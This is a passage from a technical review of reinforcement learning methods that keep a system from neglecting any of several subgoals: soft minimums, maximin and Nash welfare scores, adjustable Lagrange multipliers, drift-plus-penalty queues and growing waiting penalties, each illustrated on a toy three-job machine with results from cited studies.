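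Kim and colleagues turn a score F on each run into an ordinary reward by including the rewards earned so far, E, in the state. A step that earns r then gets a new reward of F(E + r) − F(E). These new rewards add up to the score of the whole run, so standard algorithms can maximise it. With the logarithmic soft minimum, the three-job machine's first step on job 1 would get a new reward of ln 6, or 1.79. A second step on job 1 would get only 0.61, less than a first step on job 2 (1.39) or job 3 (0.69). The machine would therefore do each job once in its first three steps.

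The enlarged state can be enormous, and some of the difficulty is unavoidable. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare. Their proof turns sharing out indivisible items into a learning problem in which the system gives away one item per step. However, *FairDICE* (2025) cites theory showing that smooth, concave scores can be tractable to optimise, and Fan and colleagues note that there is an efficient method for the Nash welfare of expected returns.

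Discounting can bring back the neglect that the score was supposed to prevent. With Humphrys's discount factor of 0.6, the steps of an endless run have a total weight of 2.5, and the first step has a weight of 1. The machine could do job 3 with probability 5/6 at the first step and never again, dividing the rest of its time equally between jobs 1 and 2. Each job would then get a third of the total weight in expectation, so this policy has the highest possible Nash welfare of expected returns. Scoring long-run averages avoids this problem, because a job must get a lasting share of the steps to raise its average.

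### Finding the highest minimum by adjusting weights

A weighted average of the returns is never lower than the lowest return, so for any nonnegative weights that add up to 1, the best weighted sum is at least as high as the best minimum. Park and colleagues show that the two are equal under the weights that minimize the best weighted sum. On the three-job machine, these weights are 3/23, 5/23 and 15/23, which make all three jobs tie, and the best weighted sum is 15/23.

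Those weights give the right value but not the right policy, because in a tie the machine could do a single job forever, which would give a minimum of 0. Park and colleagues avoid this by adding a bonus for randomness, so the system chooses each action with a probability that rises with the action's value. With a small bonus, the machine's weights settle slightly away from the tie, and it does job 3 five times as often as job 1, as the maximin rule requires.

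Their algorithm uses a neural network to estimate action values, and adjusts the weights as it learns:

1. Start with equal weights and train the network on the weighted sum.
2. Make several sets of slightly altered weights, copy the network for each set, and give each copy one training update with its own weights.
3. Use the copies to estimate the best weighted sum under each set, and fit a straight-line relationship to see how it changes with each weight.
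4. Change the weights in the direction that lowers the best weighted sum, keeping them non-negative and their total at 1.
5. Train the main network with the new weights and return to step 2.

Raising a subgoal's weight increases the best weighted sum roughly in proportion to that subgoal's return, so Step 4 moves weight from well-served subgoals to badly served ones.

Park and colleagues tested this on a version of Four-Room with one item of type 1 near one exit and three items of type 2 near another. They compared it with a network trained on the plain average of the rewards and with an earlier method that aims to maximize the expected minimum on each run.

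| Method | Type 1 collected (of 1) | Type 2 collected (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted weights | 0.96 | 2.88 |
| Plain average | 0.76 | 2.56 |
| Expected minimum on each run | 0.64 | 0.60 |

One policy can collect all four items, so the best policy under any positive weights would also be the best under the minimum. The results therefore show better learning but provide little evidence about neglect. The earlier method did badly because its minimum stays at zero until the program has collected both types, which rarely happens early in training.

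In Park and colleagues' traffic-light experiment, the goals conflict because a green light for one road is red for another. More cars came from the north and south than from the east and west, and the rewards were negative waiting times. The return for the worst-served direction was −1,455 with adjusted weights, −1,837 with the earlier method and −2,397 with the plain average. The algorithm weighted north at 0.43, south at 0.30, east at 0.15 and west at 0.12. When the researchers switched off the weight adjustment, the gap between the directions widened, so the adjustment accounts for at least part of the improvement.

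### Learning with a record of what each subgoal has earned

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, aims for a high Nash welfare on each run. It keeps a list of future rewards Q(s, a) for each state and action, with one entry per subgoal, and a running list E of the discounted rewards earned so far. At step t, counting from 0, the system usually takes the action with the highest

W(E + γᵗQ(s, a)),

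where W is Nash welfare and γ is the discount factor. Occasionally it tries a random action instead. It then receives a list of rewards r and reaches a new state s′. Looking only at future rewards, it finds the action a* in s′ with the highest Nash welfare and shifts Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a*). Finally, it adds γᵗr to E.

A subgoal that has earned little reward strongly influences the next choice, because a small gain there raises the product most. But the learned values don't depend on E, so they describe a future in which the system chooses actions without regard to what it has already earned. Fan and colleagues prove that the values converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

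Welfare Q-learning was tested on a taxi that carries one passenger at a time between fixed pairs of places. When the taxi was trained on a weighted sum of rewards, no choice of weights led it to earn rewards from every pair. With the best weights a search found, the weighted sum had the highest unweighted total reward and the lowest Nash welfare of the methods tested. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total.

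A much simpler method did almost as well. It learned a separate policy for each pair and switched between them every 227 steps, an interval also found by search. Taking turns works well when the jobs are mostly unrelated. It did worse in a second task, which was to collect gold, gems and swords, because each policy ignored nearby items of the other types. In that task, a system trained on the weighted sum neglected swords when all items were worth the same. When Fan and colleagues raised the value of a sword to 50, that system collected swords and neglected gems, while Welfare Q-learning kept roughly the same balance.

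In practice, they maximise the sum of ln(Rᵢ + λ), where λ is a small positive number that avoids taking the logarithm of 0. Adding λ weakens the guarantee against dropping a subgoal. If the three-job machine used this formula on its average returns, it would drop job 3 for any λ above about 0.68. At λ = 1, the formula is the same as the logarithmic soft minimum.

Siddique and colleagues' algorithms for the Gini score change the weights too. One version estimates the expected returns, sorts them and gives the largest weight to the lowest. It improves the policy on the resulting weighted sum, then sorts the returns again. Siddique and colleagues tested three such algorithms on protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, and on controlling traffic lights. They also tested two of the three on sharing bandwidth between 16 computers. In each case, the Gini version had a higher Gini score than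 the ordinary algorithm it was based on. With the otters and abalone, the ordinary algorithms achieved a higher average density but left the two populations much more unequal.

The traffic experiment also included a fixed cycle through all the light phases, with a frequency optimised over many simulations. This policy had the worst Gini score of all, even though it gave every road a regular turn.

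### Soft minimums compared with thresholds

Smith and colleagues compared their soft minimums with thresholded lexicographic order on four small grid tasks. Each task has one reward for completing a job and another that penalises side effects. In Breakable Bottles, for example, the program earns 25 points for each bottle it delivers and loses 1 point per step. It may drop a bottle when carrying two. A separate reward records bottles on the ground. The final assessment deducts 50 points for each bottle left there, but the program's rewards do not include this deduction.

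The table shows average scores during 5,000 training episodes, over 100 trials. The last column comes from tests in which the side-effect reward was multiplied by 100.

| Task | Logarithmic soft minimum | Thresholded order | Plain sum | Sum with side effects × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 27.42 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 3.95 |
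| Sokoban (moving a box) | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 10.86 |

The soft minimum beat the thresholded order on three tasks and did much worse on the fourth. Smith and colleagues attribute the advantage to continuous feedback, since a threshold does not measure improvements above it. They also cite earlier work in which programs using thresholds sometimes stopped doing anything useful during training when the risk of crossing the safety threshold was too high.

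The last column weakens the case for either method. Multiplying one reward by 100 only changes a weight, and that sum scored higher than the thresholded order on all four tasks. The designer still has to find the right weight, and a factor of 10 was not enough for Sokoban. These tasks also suit a sum unusually well, because the best policy finishes the job without causing lasting side effects. They don't test whether a score keeps a system returning to several competing jobs.

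### When one subgoal is hopeless

An obvious objection to the maximin rule is that a subgoal that barely responds to effort can absorb almost all of it. Suppose the reward for job 3 is 0.001 instead of 1. To equalise its returns, the three-job machine has to spend 99.95 per cent of its steps on job 3. Every job then has a return of about 0.001, and the machine does job 1 only once in 5,000 steps. If the reward for job 3 is 0, the minimum is 0 under every policy, so the rule doesn't even favour doing jobs 1 and 2. Siddique and colleagues similarly criticise maximin as potentially inefficient because it takes only one user into account.

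A common refinement, called leximin, compares the second-lowest returns when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on. It solves the case where job 3 yields nothing, giving jobs 1 and 2 a return of 1.875 each. It doesn't help when job 3 yields 0.001, because the lowest returns are no longer tied.

Another remedy is to divide each job's return by the most it could produce if the machine did nothing else. The score is then the smallest of p₁, p₂ and p₃, and maximizing it gives each job a third of the time, whatever its return. Maximizing Nash welfare gives the same split without the division, as long as every job can produce some return. Job 3 still takes a third of the machine's time for almost no return, but no more. The designer could also divide each return by a modest target and stop counting improvements beyond it. Meeting a target of 0.0001 for job 3 would take a tenth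 of the machine's time.

Under the Gini score, the machine can drop a hopeless subgoal completely, but it may do so too early. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it serves job 3 when the job yields a reward of 1 but drops it when the reward is less than about 0.8. A job that yields 0.8 is hardly hopeless, and the three weights don't show the designer where the cut-off lies.

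## Minimum levels enforced by adjustable penalties

A designer can avoid a hidden cut-off by setting a minimum level for each subgoal and looking for the policy with the highest total among those that reach every minimum. A decision problem with such limits is called a constrained Markov decision process.

Suppose the three-job machine must spend at least 10 per cent of its steps on each job. The problem is then to

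maximise 5p₁ + 3p₂ + p₃, with p₁, p₂ and p₃ all at least 0.1.

Moving a step from job 2 to job 1 gains 2 points, and moving one from job 3 gains 4. The best split therefore gives jobs 2 and 3 exactly their minimums of 10 per cent each and job 1 the other 80 per cent, for an average of 4.4 points per step. Doing only job 1 would earn 5 points per step, so the minimums lower the average by 0.6.

Outside special cases, no Markov reward gives the same ranking of policies as this problem, and applying the minimums to expected averages violates the axioms of independence and continuity. The usual solution methods still use weighted sums but let the weights change.

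### Multipliers that make every job worth the same

A multiplier λᵢ is an extra weight on subgoal i, which the system earns in proportion to how far it exceeds the minimum and pays in proportion to how far it falls short. Adding one multiplier for each job gives a score called the Lagrangian:

L = 5p₁ + 3p₂ + p₃ + λ₁(p₁ − 0.1) + λ₂(p₂ − 0.1) + λ₃(p₃ − 0.1).

A step on job 1 is now worth 5 + λ₁, a step on job 2 is worth 3 + λ₂, and a step on job 3 is worth 1 + λ₃. Job 1 exceeds its minimum, and the multiplier for any such job is zero, so λ₁ = 0. The 80/10/10 split uses all three jobs, so it can maximise L only if a step on each is worth the same. Since a step on job 1 is worth 5, λ₂ must be 2 and λ₃ must be 4. The highest value of L is then 5 − 0.1 × (0 + 2 + 4) = 4.4, which is the best total under the minimums.

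Each multiplier also gives the rate at which the best total falls as the corresponding minimum rises. Job 3's multiplier is 4, so raising its minimum from 10 to 11 per cent would lower the best total by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04.

But with these multipliers every job is worth 5, so every policy gets the same score, including one that never does job 3. Multipliers of 0, 2 and 4 have the same effect as weights of 1, 5/3 and 5 on the original rewards. These weights are in the proportion 1/5 to 1/3 to 1, which also produced the tie in the weighted sums.

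### A fixed penalty on the shortfall

A penalty that stops at the minimum breaks the tie. Suppose the designer leaves job 2 aside and subtracts k points for each unit by which job 3's long-run share falls short of 0.1. The score is

5p₁ + 3p₂ + p₃ − k × max(0, 0.1 − p₃).

With k = 3, doing only job 1 scores 5 − 0.3 = 4.7, and giving job 3 its 10 per cent scores 4.6, so the machine drops job 3. With k = 5, the scores are 4.5 and 4.6, so the machine gives job 3 exactly 10 per cent. The switch comes at k = 4, the value of the multiplier. Any higher k gives the same result, because the penalty disappears once job 3 reaches its minimum. By contrast, if a weight on job 3 is slightly too high, the machine spends all its time on that job.

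The designer still has to know that the penalty rate must exceed 4. If the reward for job 1 increased from 5 to 8, this threshold would rise to 7, and a penalty rate of 5 would no longer protect job 3. In a system as complicated as the House Robot, nobody knows the thresholds in advance.

### Adjusting the multipliers

An algorithm can search for the multipliers by watching which minimums the system misses. The standard procedure divides time into blocks, called epochs:

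1. Set all the multipliers to 0.
2. For one epoch, follow a policy that maximises the weighted sum under the current multipliers.
3. Compare each subgoal's average over the epoch with its minimum.
4. Raise the multiplier by η times any shortfall, or lower it by η times any surplus, but never below 0. The number η is the step size.
5. Start the next epoch with the new multipliers.

Suppose the three-job machine has epochs of 100 steps and a step size of 0.5. It starts on job 1, and each epoch without job 3 raises λ₃ by 0.05. After about 80 epochs, λ₃ passes 4 and job 3 becomes the most valuable job. The machine then does job 3 for a whole epoch, λ₃ falls by 0.45, and the machine doesn't return to job 3 for about nine epochs. Job 2 goes through the same cycle, with its multiplier staying near 2.

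Across epochs, the shares approach 80, 10 and 10 per cent, but no single epoch has that split. Smaller steps don't help, because for almost any multipliers one job is strictly best and the machine does only that job. If the designer stops the updates and keeps the latest policy, the machine does a single job from then on.

### A monitoring task that no weights solve

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of this failure. An agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time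 in each place.

A weighted sum pays 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. There are three main cases:

- If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ as often as it can, which is every second step. Even if it divides the other steps evenly, R₁ and R₂ get only a quarter of the time each.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays in R₁ for ever.
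- If λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁, it stays in R₂ for ever.

When both multipliers equal 1, every policy gets the same score. The right policy is among the best, but so is every wrong one.

The lowest value that the best Lagrangian score can take, over all non-negative multipliers, equals the best constrained reward, so the failure isn't caused by a gap between the constrained problem and its weighted version. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of recovering a policy from this shared value. For any fixed weights, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness, but a constrained problem often needs a random policy. When it does, the best policies at the right multipliers must include others besides the one the designer wants. They expect such cases to be widespread.

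Their remedy is to treat the multipliers as part of the state. In training, the program learns from many combinations of ordinary states and multipliers a policy that maximises the weighted sum for whatever multipliers it is given. This is ordinary reinforcement learning on a larger state, with no updates to the multipliers. The updates begin when the system is deployed and continue for as long as it runs. The multipliers then serve as a memory of past shortfalls. If a multiplier starts at 0 and never hits its lower limit, it equals the step size times the accumulated shortfall, so a place that the agent has neglected gets a higher weight until the agent goes back.

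Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove two results about this method, assuming the learned policy is the best one for each set of multipliers. With probability 1, every long-run average on a run reaches its minimum. The expected long-run average of the main reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which any reward can differ from its minimum in one step. Besides bounded rewards, the proof mainly requires that some policy exceed every minimum by a margin and that the average over an epoch be an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average.

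They ran the three-place example for 1,000 epochs of ten steps with a step size of 0.5. At epoch 989, the multiplier for R₁ passed 1, and the policy in R₁ switched at once from always leaving to always staying. Neither policy solves the task, but the system spent an average of a third of its time in R₁.

They also tried a common alternative, the primal-dual method, which improves the policy a little after each epoch instead of having the best policy ready for every set of multipliers. In a run of 400,000 epochs with much smaller step sizes, the multiplier passed 1 at about epoch 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about epoch 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do. The shortfall kept growing in the meantime.

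A larger test used a square area with four regions that needed at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the agent's time. After a million training iterations, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the system 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four minimums. This supports the claim about single runs. The test was easy in other respects, because the minimums add up to only half the agent's time and there was no main reward to maximise. It therefore provides no evidence about how much of a main reward the agent would lose by meeting the minimums.

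### Policies that settle down

Some designers want a finished policy that they can inspect and install. They could average all the policies from the search, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that this is hard with neural networks, because averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour, and storing every past network is impractical.

Another option is to change the algorithm so that the policy itself converges. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) distinguishes between methods that guarantee convergence only for the average of the policies and methods that guarantee it for the last policy. Several methods of the second kind have proofs only for a single constraint. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a Lagrangian with a bonus for randomness, which also breaks ties under the maximin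 rule.

On the three-job machine, such a bonus makes the chance of choosing each job proportional to e^(v/τ), where v is the value of a step on that job and τ is the size of the bonus. With τ = 0.1, multipliers of 0, 1.79 and 3.79 give chances of 80, 10 and 10 per cent. The designer can now freeze the multipliers, but because each job is drawn at random, there is still no limit on the gap between steps on the same job. After any step on job 3, there is a 35 per cent chance that the next ten steps all go to other jobs.

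### Multipliers as a backlog of debts

Engineers who design data networks arrived at the same mechanism from another direction. Give each job a debt that starts at 0, grows by 0.1 at every step and falls by 1 whenever the machine does the job, but never goes below 0. At each step, the machine does the job with the largest value of

V × payment + debt,

where the payments are 5, 3 and 1 and V is the weight on payment. Dividing by V shows that the debt divided by V is a multiplier, with a step size of 1/V and an epoch of one step.

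At first the machine does job 1, which scores 5V, while the other jobs' debts grow. Job 2 gets its first turn when its debt passes 2V, after about 20V steps, and job 3 when its debt passes 4V, after about 40V steps. From then on, each debt stays close to its threshold. With V = 10, for example, the machine first does job 3 at step 403, then settles into a ten-step cycle, with eight steps on job 1 and one on each of the others.

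Huang and Neely (2009) prove in *Delay Reduction via Lagrange Multipliers in Stochastic Network Optimization* that debts generally behave this way. If the right multipliers are unique, the debts tend to stay near V times those multipliers. In problems with a finite set of actions, the probability that the debts are far from these values typically falls exponentially with the distance. For the three-job machine, the multipliers 0, 2 and 4 give debts of about 0, 2V and 4V.

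The rule is called drift-plus-penalty. The drift is the expected growth in the sum of the squared debts, and the penalty is whatever the designer wants to keep low, such as power consumption or lost payment. *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization* (Neely, 2014) gives the example of a base station that sends data to several users over channels of varying quality. The station has to transmit each user's data as fast as new data arrives, using as little power as possible. Here the debts are real queues of data. The station needs to know the current state of the channels but not the probabilities of future states.

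Neely proves that the average penalty is never more than B/V above the lowest possible. B is a constant upper bound on half the expected sum of the squared changes in the debts, calculated before any negative debt is set to zero. On the three-job machine, one debt falls by 0.9 at each step and the other two rise by 0.1, so B = (0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.415. The table compares this guarantee with what the machine earns when ties go to the lower-numbered job.

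| V | First step on job 3 | Long-run total | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 6 | 3.92 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 43 | 4.40 | 3.985 |
| 10 | 403 | 4.40 | 4.358 |
| 100 | 4,003 | 4.40 | 4.395 |

With V = 0, the machine ignores payment and rotates through the jobs. At V = 0.1, it clears debts while they are still small, so jobs 2 and 3 get more than their minimums. By V = 1, it earns the full 4.4, and raising V further only delays job 3's first turn.

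### What the delay buys

A large V is more useful when rewards vary. Suppose job 1 is worth either 9 points or 1 at each step, with equal chances. Doing job 3 gives up 8 points when job 1 is worth 9, but only 2 when job 1 is worth 1, because the machine would otherwise do job 2. Under the debt rule, the machine does job 3 at a low-reward step once the debt passes about 2V, and at a high-reward step only once it passes about 8V. With V = 0.1, six high-reward steps in a row are enough to raise the debt from the lower threshold to the higher one, which happens often. With V = 10, it would take about 600, so the machine can nearly always wait for a low-reward step, but the wait has no fixed length.

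The debt also shows how long the averages take to reach their minimums. As long as job 3's debt has never hit zero, the job's share of the time after t steps is 0.1 minus the debt divided by t. With V = 10 and a debt of 40, job 3 has had 9 per cent of the time after 4,000 steps and 9.9 per cent after 40,000. In general, getting within a small error ε of the best total takes a V of about 1/ε. The debts are then also of order 1/ε, so the shortfall takes about 1/ε² steps to drop to ε, and halving the error takes about four times as many steps. Neely proves this rate for any problem that has suitable multipliers, even if no policy exceeds the minimums by a margin.

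If the debts are real requests, each request also has to wait its turn. *Achieving Utility-Delay-Reliability Tradeoff in Stochastic Network Optimization with Finite Buffers* (2015) converts backlog into delay with Little's law, by which the average wait equals the average backlog divided by the arrival rate. If one request for job 3 arrives every ten steps and the backlog averages 40 requests, the average wait is 400 steps, even though the machine does job 3 every ten steps.

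Huang and Neely found a way to remove most of this wait. Since the debts stay near a known multiple of the multipliers, placeholders can replace real requests in most of the backlog. If the three-job machine started with debts of 20 and 40 for jobs 2 and 3 and V = 10, it would do job 3 at step 3 instead of step 403. For problems with a finite set of actions, their method reduces the delay from order V to order (log V)² and keeps the penalty within order 1/V of the lowest possible. It has to discard a small fraction of the requests, so it doesn't suit a system that must serve every request.

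### Average levels, single runs and gaps

If the minimums apply only to expected averages, the machine can solve the constrained problem by choosing one job at random before it starts, with probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, and doing only that job forever. Multipliers that keep changing while the machine works prevent this, because they depend on what has happened in the current run. That is why Calvo-Fullana and colleagues can guarantee the minimum levels with probability 1.

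Enforcing a minimum level on every run still allows ever longer gaps in attention to a goal, because the debt only has to grow more slowly than the number of steps. A machine that works in longer and longer blocks can meet the minimum, since its largest debts grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

A hard limit on the debt also limits the gap. A gap of g steps adds 0.1g to job 3's debt, so if the debt can never exceed D, the machine can never go much more than 10D steps without doing job 3. The debt rule sets such a limit on the three-job machine because payments are bounded and any job is available at any step. The limit rises with V, so a designer who wants short gaps has to accept a low V.

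Neely, Saber Tehrani and Dimakis (2010), in *Efficient Algorithms for Renewable Energy Allocation to Delay Tolerant Consumers*, designed a rule with an explicit limit on waiting. A supplier of wind or solar power receives requests for energy and serves them in order of arrival. It can buy extra energy from outside at a varying price. The rule keeps two backlogs. One is the real queue of requests. The other grows by a fixed amount ε at every step on which somebody is waiting, even if no new request has arrived, and falls as the supplier provides energy. The supplier buys when the two backlogs together exceed V times the current price. No request then waits longer than

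(2V × highest price + largest arrival in one step + ε)/ε

steps, rounded up. With V = 10, a highest price of 1, a largest arrival of 1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 43 steps. If ε is no larger than the average demand or the average supply, whichever is greater, the average cost stays within a constant divided by V of the lowest possible. The proof needs the supplier to be able to buy enough at any step to cover the largest arrival. A household robot that may find its way to a fire blocked has no such reserve.

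### Stricter limits from a larger state

A designer who cares about each run can also include the run's record in the state and penalise violations directly. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) considers runs of limited length in which the system collects costs and has a budget for them. The state includes the cost so far, and a run that exceeds the budget incurs a penalty of k times its total cost.

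Suppose the three-job machine works in episodes of ten steps, and each step on a job other than job 3 uses 1 unit of a budget of 9. Doing only job 1 earns 50 but exceeds the budget, so the machine loses 10 times k. Doing job 3 once and job 1 the rest of the time earns 46 and stays within the budget. If k is above 0.4, the machine does job 3 in every episode. It could do job 3 first in one episode and last in the next, so the gap can be at most 19 steps.

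A penalty rate of k = 0 imposes no constraint, while an infinite k forbids any run from exceeding the budget. Jiang and colleagues also derive finite rates high enough to keep the expected cost within the budget, or to keep the probability of exceeding it below a chosen α. For the probability constraint, the rate is the reward given up by never exceeding the budget, divided by α times the budget. In the example, with α = 0.1, this gives 4/(0.1 × 9), or about 4.4, which is eleven times the rate the machine needs. The formula therefore satisfies the constraint but can give a much higher rate than necessary.

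Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 64 squares, where the program earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The short route crosses pits, which each add a cost of between 1 and 1.5. The expected cost may not exceed 2. Both of their algorithms stayed within the limit after about 1,000 episodes. Of the two earlier methods they compared, one earned more but incurred over twice the permitted cost, and the other converged slowest and also exceeded the limit. With a penalty rate of 0.001, Jiang and colleagues' method behaved almost as if there were no penalty. They concede that the starting rate and its lower limit may need tuning for each environment, although adjustable multipliers were meant to avoid such tuning.

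Other researchers want the limit to hold in every state, not only over a whole run. A single multiplier then penalises all states alike, including those that already meet the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such limits in principle need a separate multiplier for each state, which means infinitely many multipliers when the states are continuous. A neural network can estimate them, but the system then has to learn the multipliers correctly as well.

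### Minimum levels that no policy can reach

All these guarantees assume that the minimums are achievable together. This is easy to check on the three-job machine, because the minimum shares must add up to at most 1. It is harder to check in a house like the one in Humphrys's simulation, where people dropped a new piece of dirt every three steps, so no robot could average one piece every two steps, however much time it gave to cleaning.

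Suppose a designer demands 50 per cent of the machine's time for each of the three jobs. The debts now grow by a total of 1.5 at each step, but the machine can reduce them by only 1. They therefore rise without limit, and the payments of 5, 3 and 1 matter less and less in comparison. In the long run, each job gets a third of the time and falls short of its minimum by the same amount. If the designer instead demands 70, 30 and 30 per cent, the jobs get 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

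A fixed penalty on the shortfall gives a very different result. With minimums of 50 per cent and a penalty rate of 10 on each job, the machine fills the minimums in order of payment. Jobs 1 and 2 get half the time each, and job 3 gets none, although the same penalty protected it when the minimums were achievable. A higher rate makes no difference, because it raises the value of all three jobs equally.

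*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars, uses the size of the multiplier as a diagnosis. A multiplier of zero means that the limit does not matter in that state, a finite one means that the system is right at the limit, and an infinite one means that the limit cannot be met. But a running system never shows an infinite multiplier, only a rising one, and a multiplier can also rise when the limit can be met. With V = 100, job 3's debt climbs steadily for 4,000 steps even when the minimums are achievable.

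Capping the multipliers stops them from growing without limit, but it can also make the machine neglect a job. If job 3's multiplier is capped at 3, a step on job 3 is never worth more than 4, and the machine never works on that job.

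## Rewards that grow while a subgoal waits

Multipliers and debts change the weights while the system runs. A designer can instead record each subgoal's urgency in the state and make the subgoal's reward depend on it. The reward is then an ordinary Markov reward on a state enlarged to include urgency, and a sum with fixed weights can bring the system back to every subgoal.

Humphrys similarly assumed that goals become less urgent while they control the system or more urgent while they are ignored. He calls this "quite a weak assumption" and thinks it fits most problems in which goals need to alternate. The exception is a behaviour that can earn high rewards indefinitely, such as job 1 on the three-job machine.

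Humphrys's example is an animal that has to feed and clean itself. Its state includes its hunger and dirtiness, each on a scale from 0 to 2. A meal brings a larger reward when the animal is hungrier, so the feeding learner's W-value rises with hunger. The cleaning learner's W-value likewise rises with dirtiness. Feeding wins whenever the animal is hungry at all. Eating reduces hunger, so cleaning can win once the animal is no longer hungry, but only if it is very dirty.

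This depends on the animal eating faster than it gets hungry. If its hunger never falls below level 1, it never cleans itself, because the reward for cleaning stops rising once dirtiness reaches its maximum, level 2.

### Waiting time and real need

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had a different model, in which pressure to perform a behaviour builds up while the animal isn't performing it and drains while it is. Because the pressure depends only on time, an animal may perform a behaviour unrelated to its situation, which ethologists call vacuum activity, or stop a task before finishing it.

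Humphrys accepts that some animals seem to do this, but he agrees with an earlier researcher, Tyrrell, that it is a flaw in any method of choosing actions. If the state includes hunger, it contains the reason for each switch, and a designer can inspect that reason afterwards. He also argues that the state can produce the effects of time-sharing, because an activity that goes on long enough changes some internal sense, and that change can give another goal priority.

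A counter of the steps since job 3 was last done is also part of the state, so the two views differ mainly in what the number measures. Elapsed time is a good measure of need for a battery that drains steadily, but a poor one for fires that start at random. A House Robot driven by such a counter would go to fight fires after a quiet spell even if it could see that nothing was burning.

### Growing and capped penalties

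On the three-job machine, waiting time is the only possible measure of need. Suppose the designer leaves job 2 aside and charges the machine c points per step for each step that job 3 has waited. Each turn on job 3 costs the machine 4 points of lost payment. If it does job 3 every g steps, the waits between turns run from 1 to g − 1, so its average loss per step is

4/g + c(g − 1)/2.

As the gap g grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest when g is the square root of 8/c, which is 20 steps for c = 0.02. The machine then earns an average of 4.61 points per step after subtracting the penalty. If it never did job 3, the penalty would grow without limit.

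The designer can choose a gap and then calculate the penalty that produces it, and a mistake does little damage. If the reward for job 1 rose from 5 to 8, the best gap would grow only from 20 steps to 26. A fixed penalty on the shortfall in job 3's share could fail completely after the same change.

A flat penalty on waiting has a similar weakness. Suppose the machine loses m points at every step when it has not done job 3 in the last K steps. For any gap g of at least K, the average loss is

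m + (4 − mK)/g.

If mK is below 4, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the machine drops job 3. If mK is above 4, the best gap is K. With K = 20 and m = 0.1, mK is 2. The machine then loses 0.1 points per step if it never does job 3 and 0.2 if it does it on time, so it drops the job.

Capping the growing penalty brings back the same problem. With c = 0.02, serving job 3 every 20 steps loses 0.39 points per step, including the reward given up to serve it. If the penalty is capped at 0.3 points per step, the system loses fewer points by neglecting job 3.

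| Penalty for job 3's wait, per step | Best gap, long-run average | Best gap, discount factor 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 × the wait | 20 | 82 |
| 0.02 × the wait, at most 0.5 | 20 | never done |
| 0.02 × the wait, at most 0.3 | never done | never done |
| 0.3 after 20 steps | 20 | never done |
| 0.1 after 20 steps | never done | never done |

The last column uses Humphrys's discount factor. Doing job 3 loses 4 points now, while the relief from the penalty is spread over later steps that count for less. All future penalties together are worth at most 2.5 times the cap, so any cap below 1.6 lets the machine drop job 3. The uncapped penalty still gets job 3 done, but only after a wait of about 80 steps.

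A penalty that grows without limit while a subgoal waits rules out neglecting that subgoal forever, as long as the rewards for the other subgoals are bounded. A capped penalty rules this out only if the cap is high enough, given those rewards and the discount factor.

### Ageing in operating systems

Operating systems have long had the same problem. If a computer always runs the program with the highest priority, a low-priority program may never run. Engineers call this starvation. An established solution is ageing, which raises a program's priority the longer it waits and returns it to its original level after the program runs.

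Suppose the three jobs have priorities of 5, 3 and 1, and each priority rises by 0.1 for every step since the machine last did that job. The machine mostly does job 1, but it does job 2 about every 22 steps and job 3 about every 42, so no job can wait much longer than 42 steps. But if job 3's priority could not rise above 4, the machine would never do it.

Ageing changes the rule for choosing a job but does not change the rewards, so the machine is not maximising anything. Ageing also keeps no record of past shortfalls, unlike the debts used in network scheduling, which carry missed work forward.

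Humphrys compared his method with operating systems and found their ideas hard to use because of the assumptions behind them. A scheduler gives a program slices of processor time whether or not the moment is right for it to run. It treats all losses as the same, since a program that misses a turn only has to wait, and it cannot represent a program that benefits from another program's turn. These simplifications do little harm when a program can use the processor at almost any time. They suit the three-job machine for the same reason, but they do not suit a robot that can fight a fire only while one is burning.

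### Rewarding the reduction of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that animals derive their rewards from their needs. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to their ideal values, called setpoints. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the current values and h₁*, h₂* and so on the setpoints, the drive is

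D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Food is rewarding to a hungry animal because it reduces the drive, and food beyond the setpoint is punishing because it increases the drive again.

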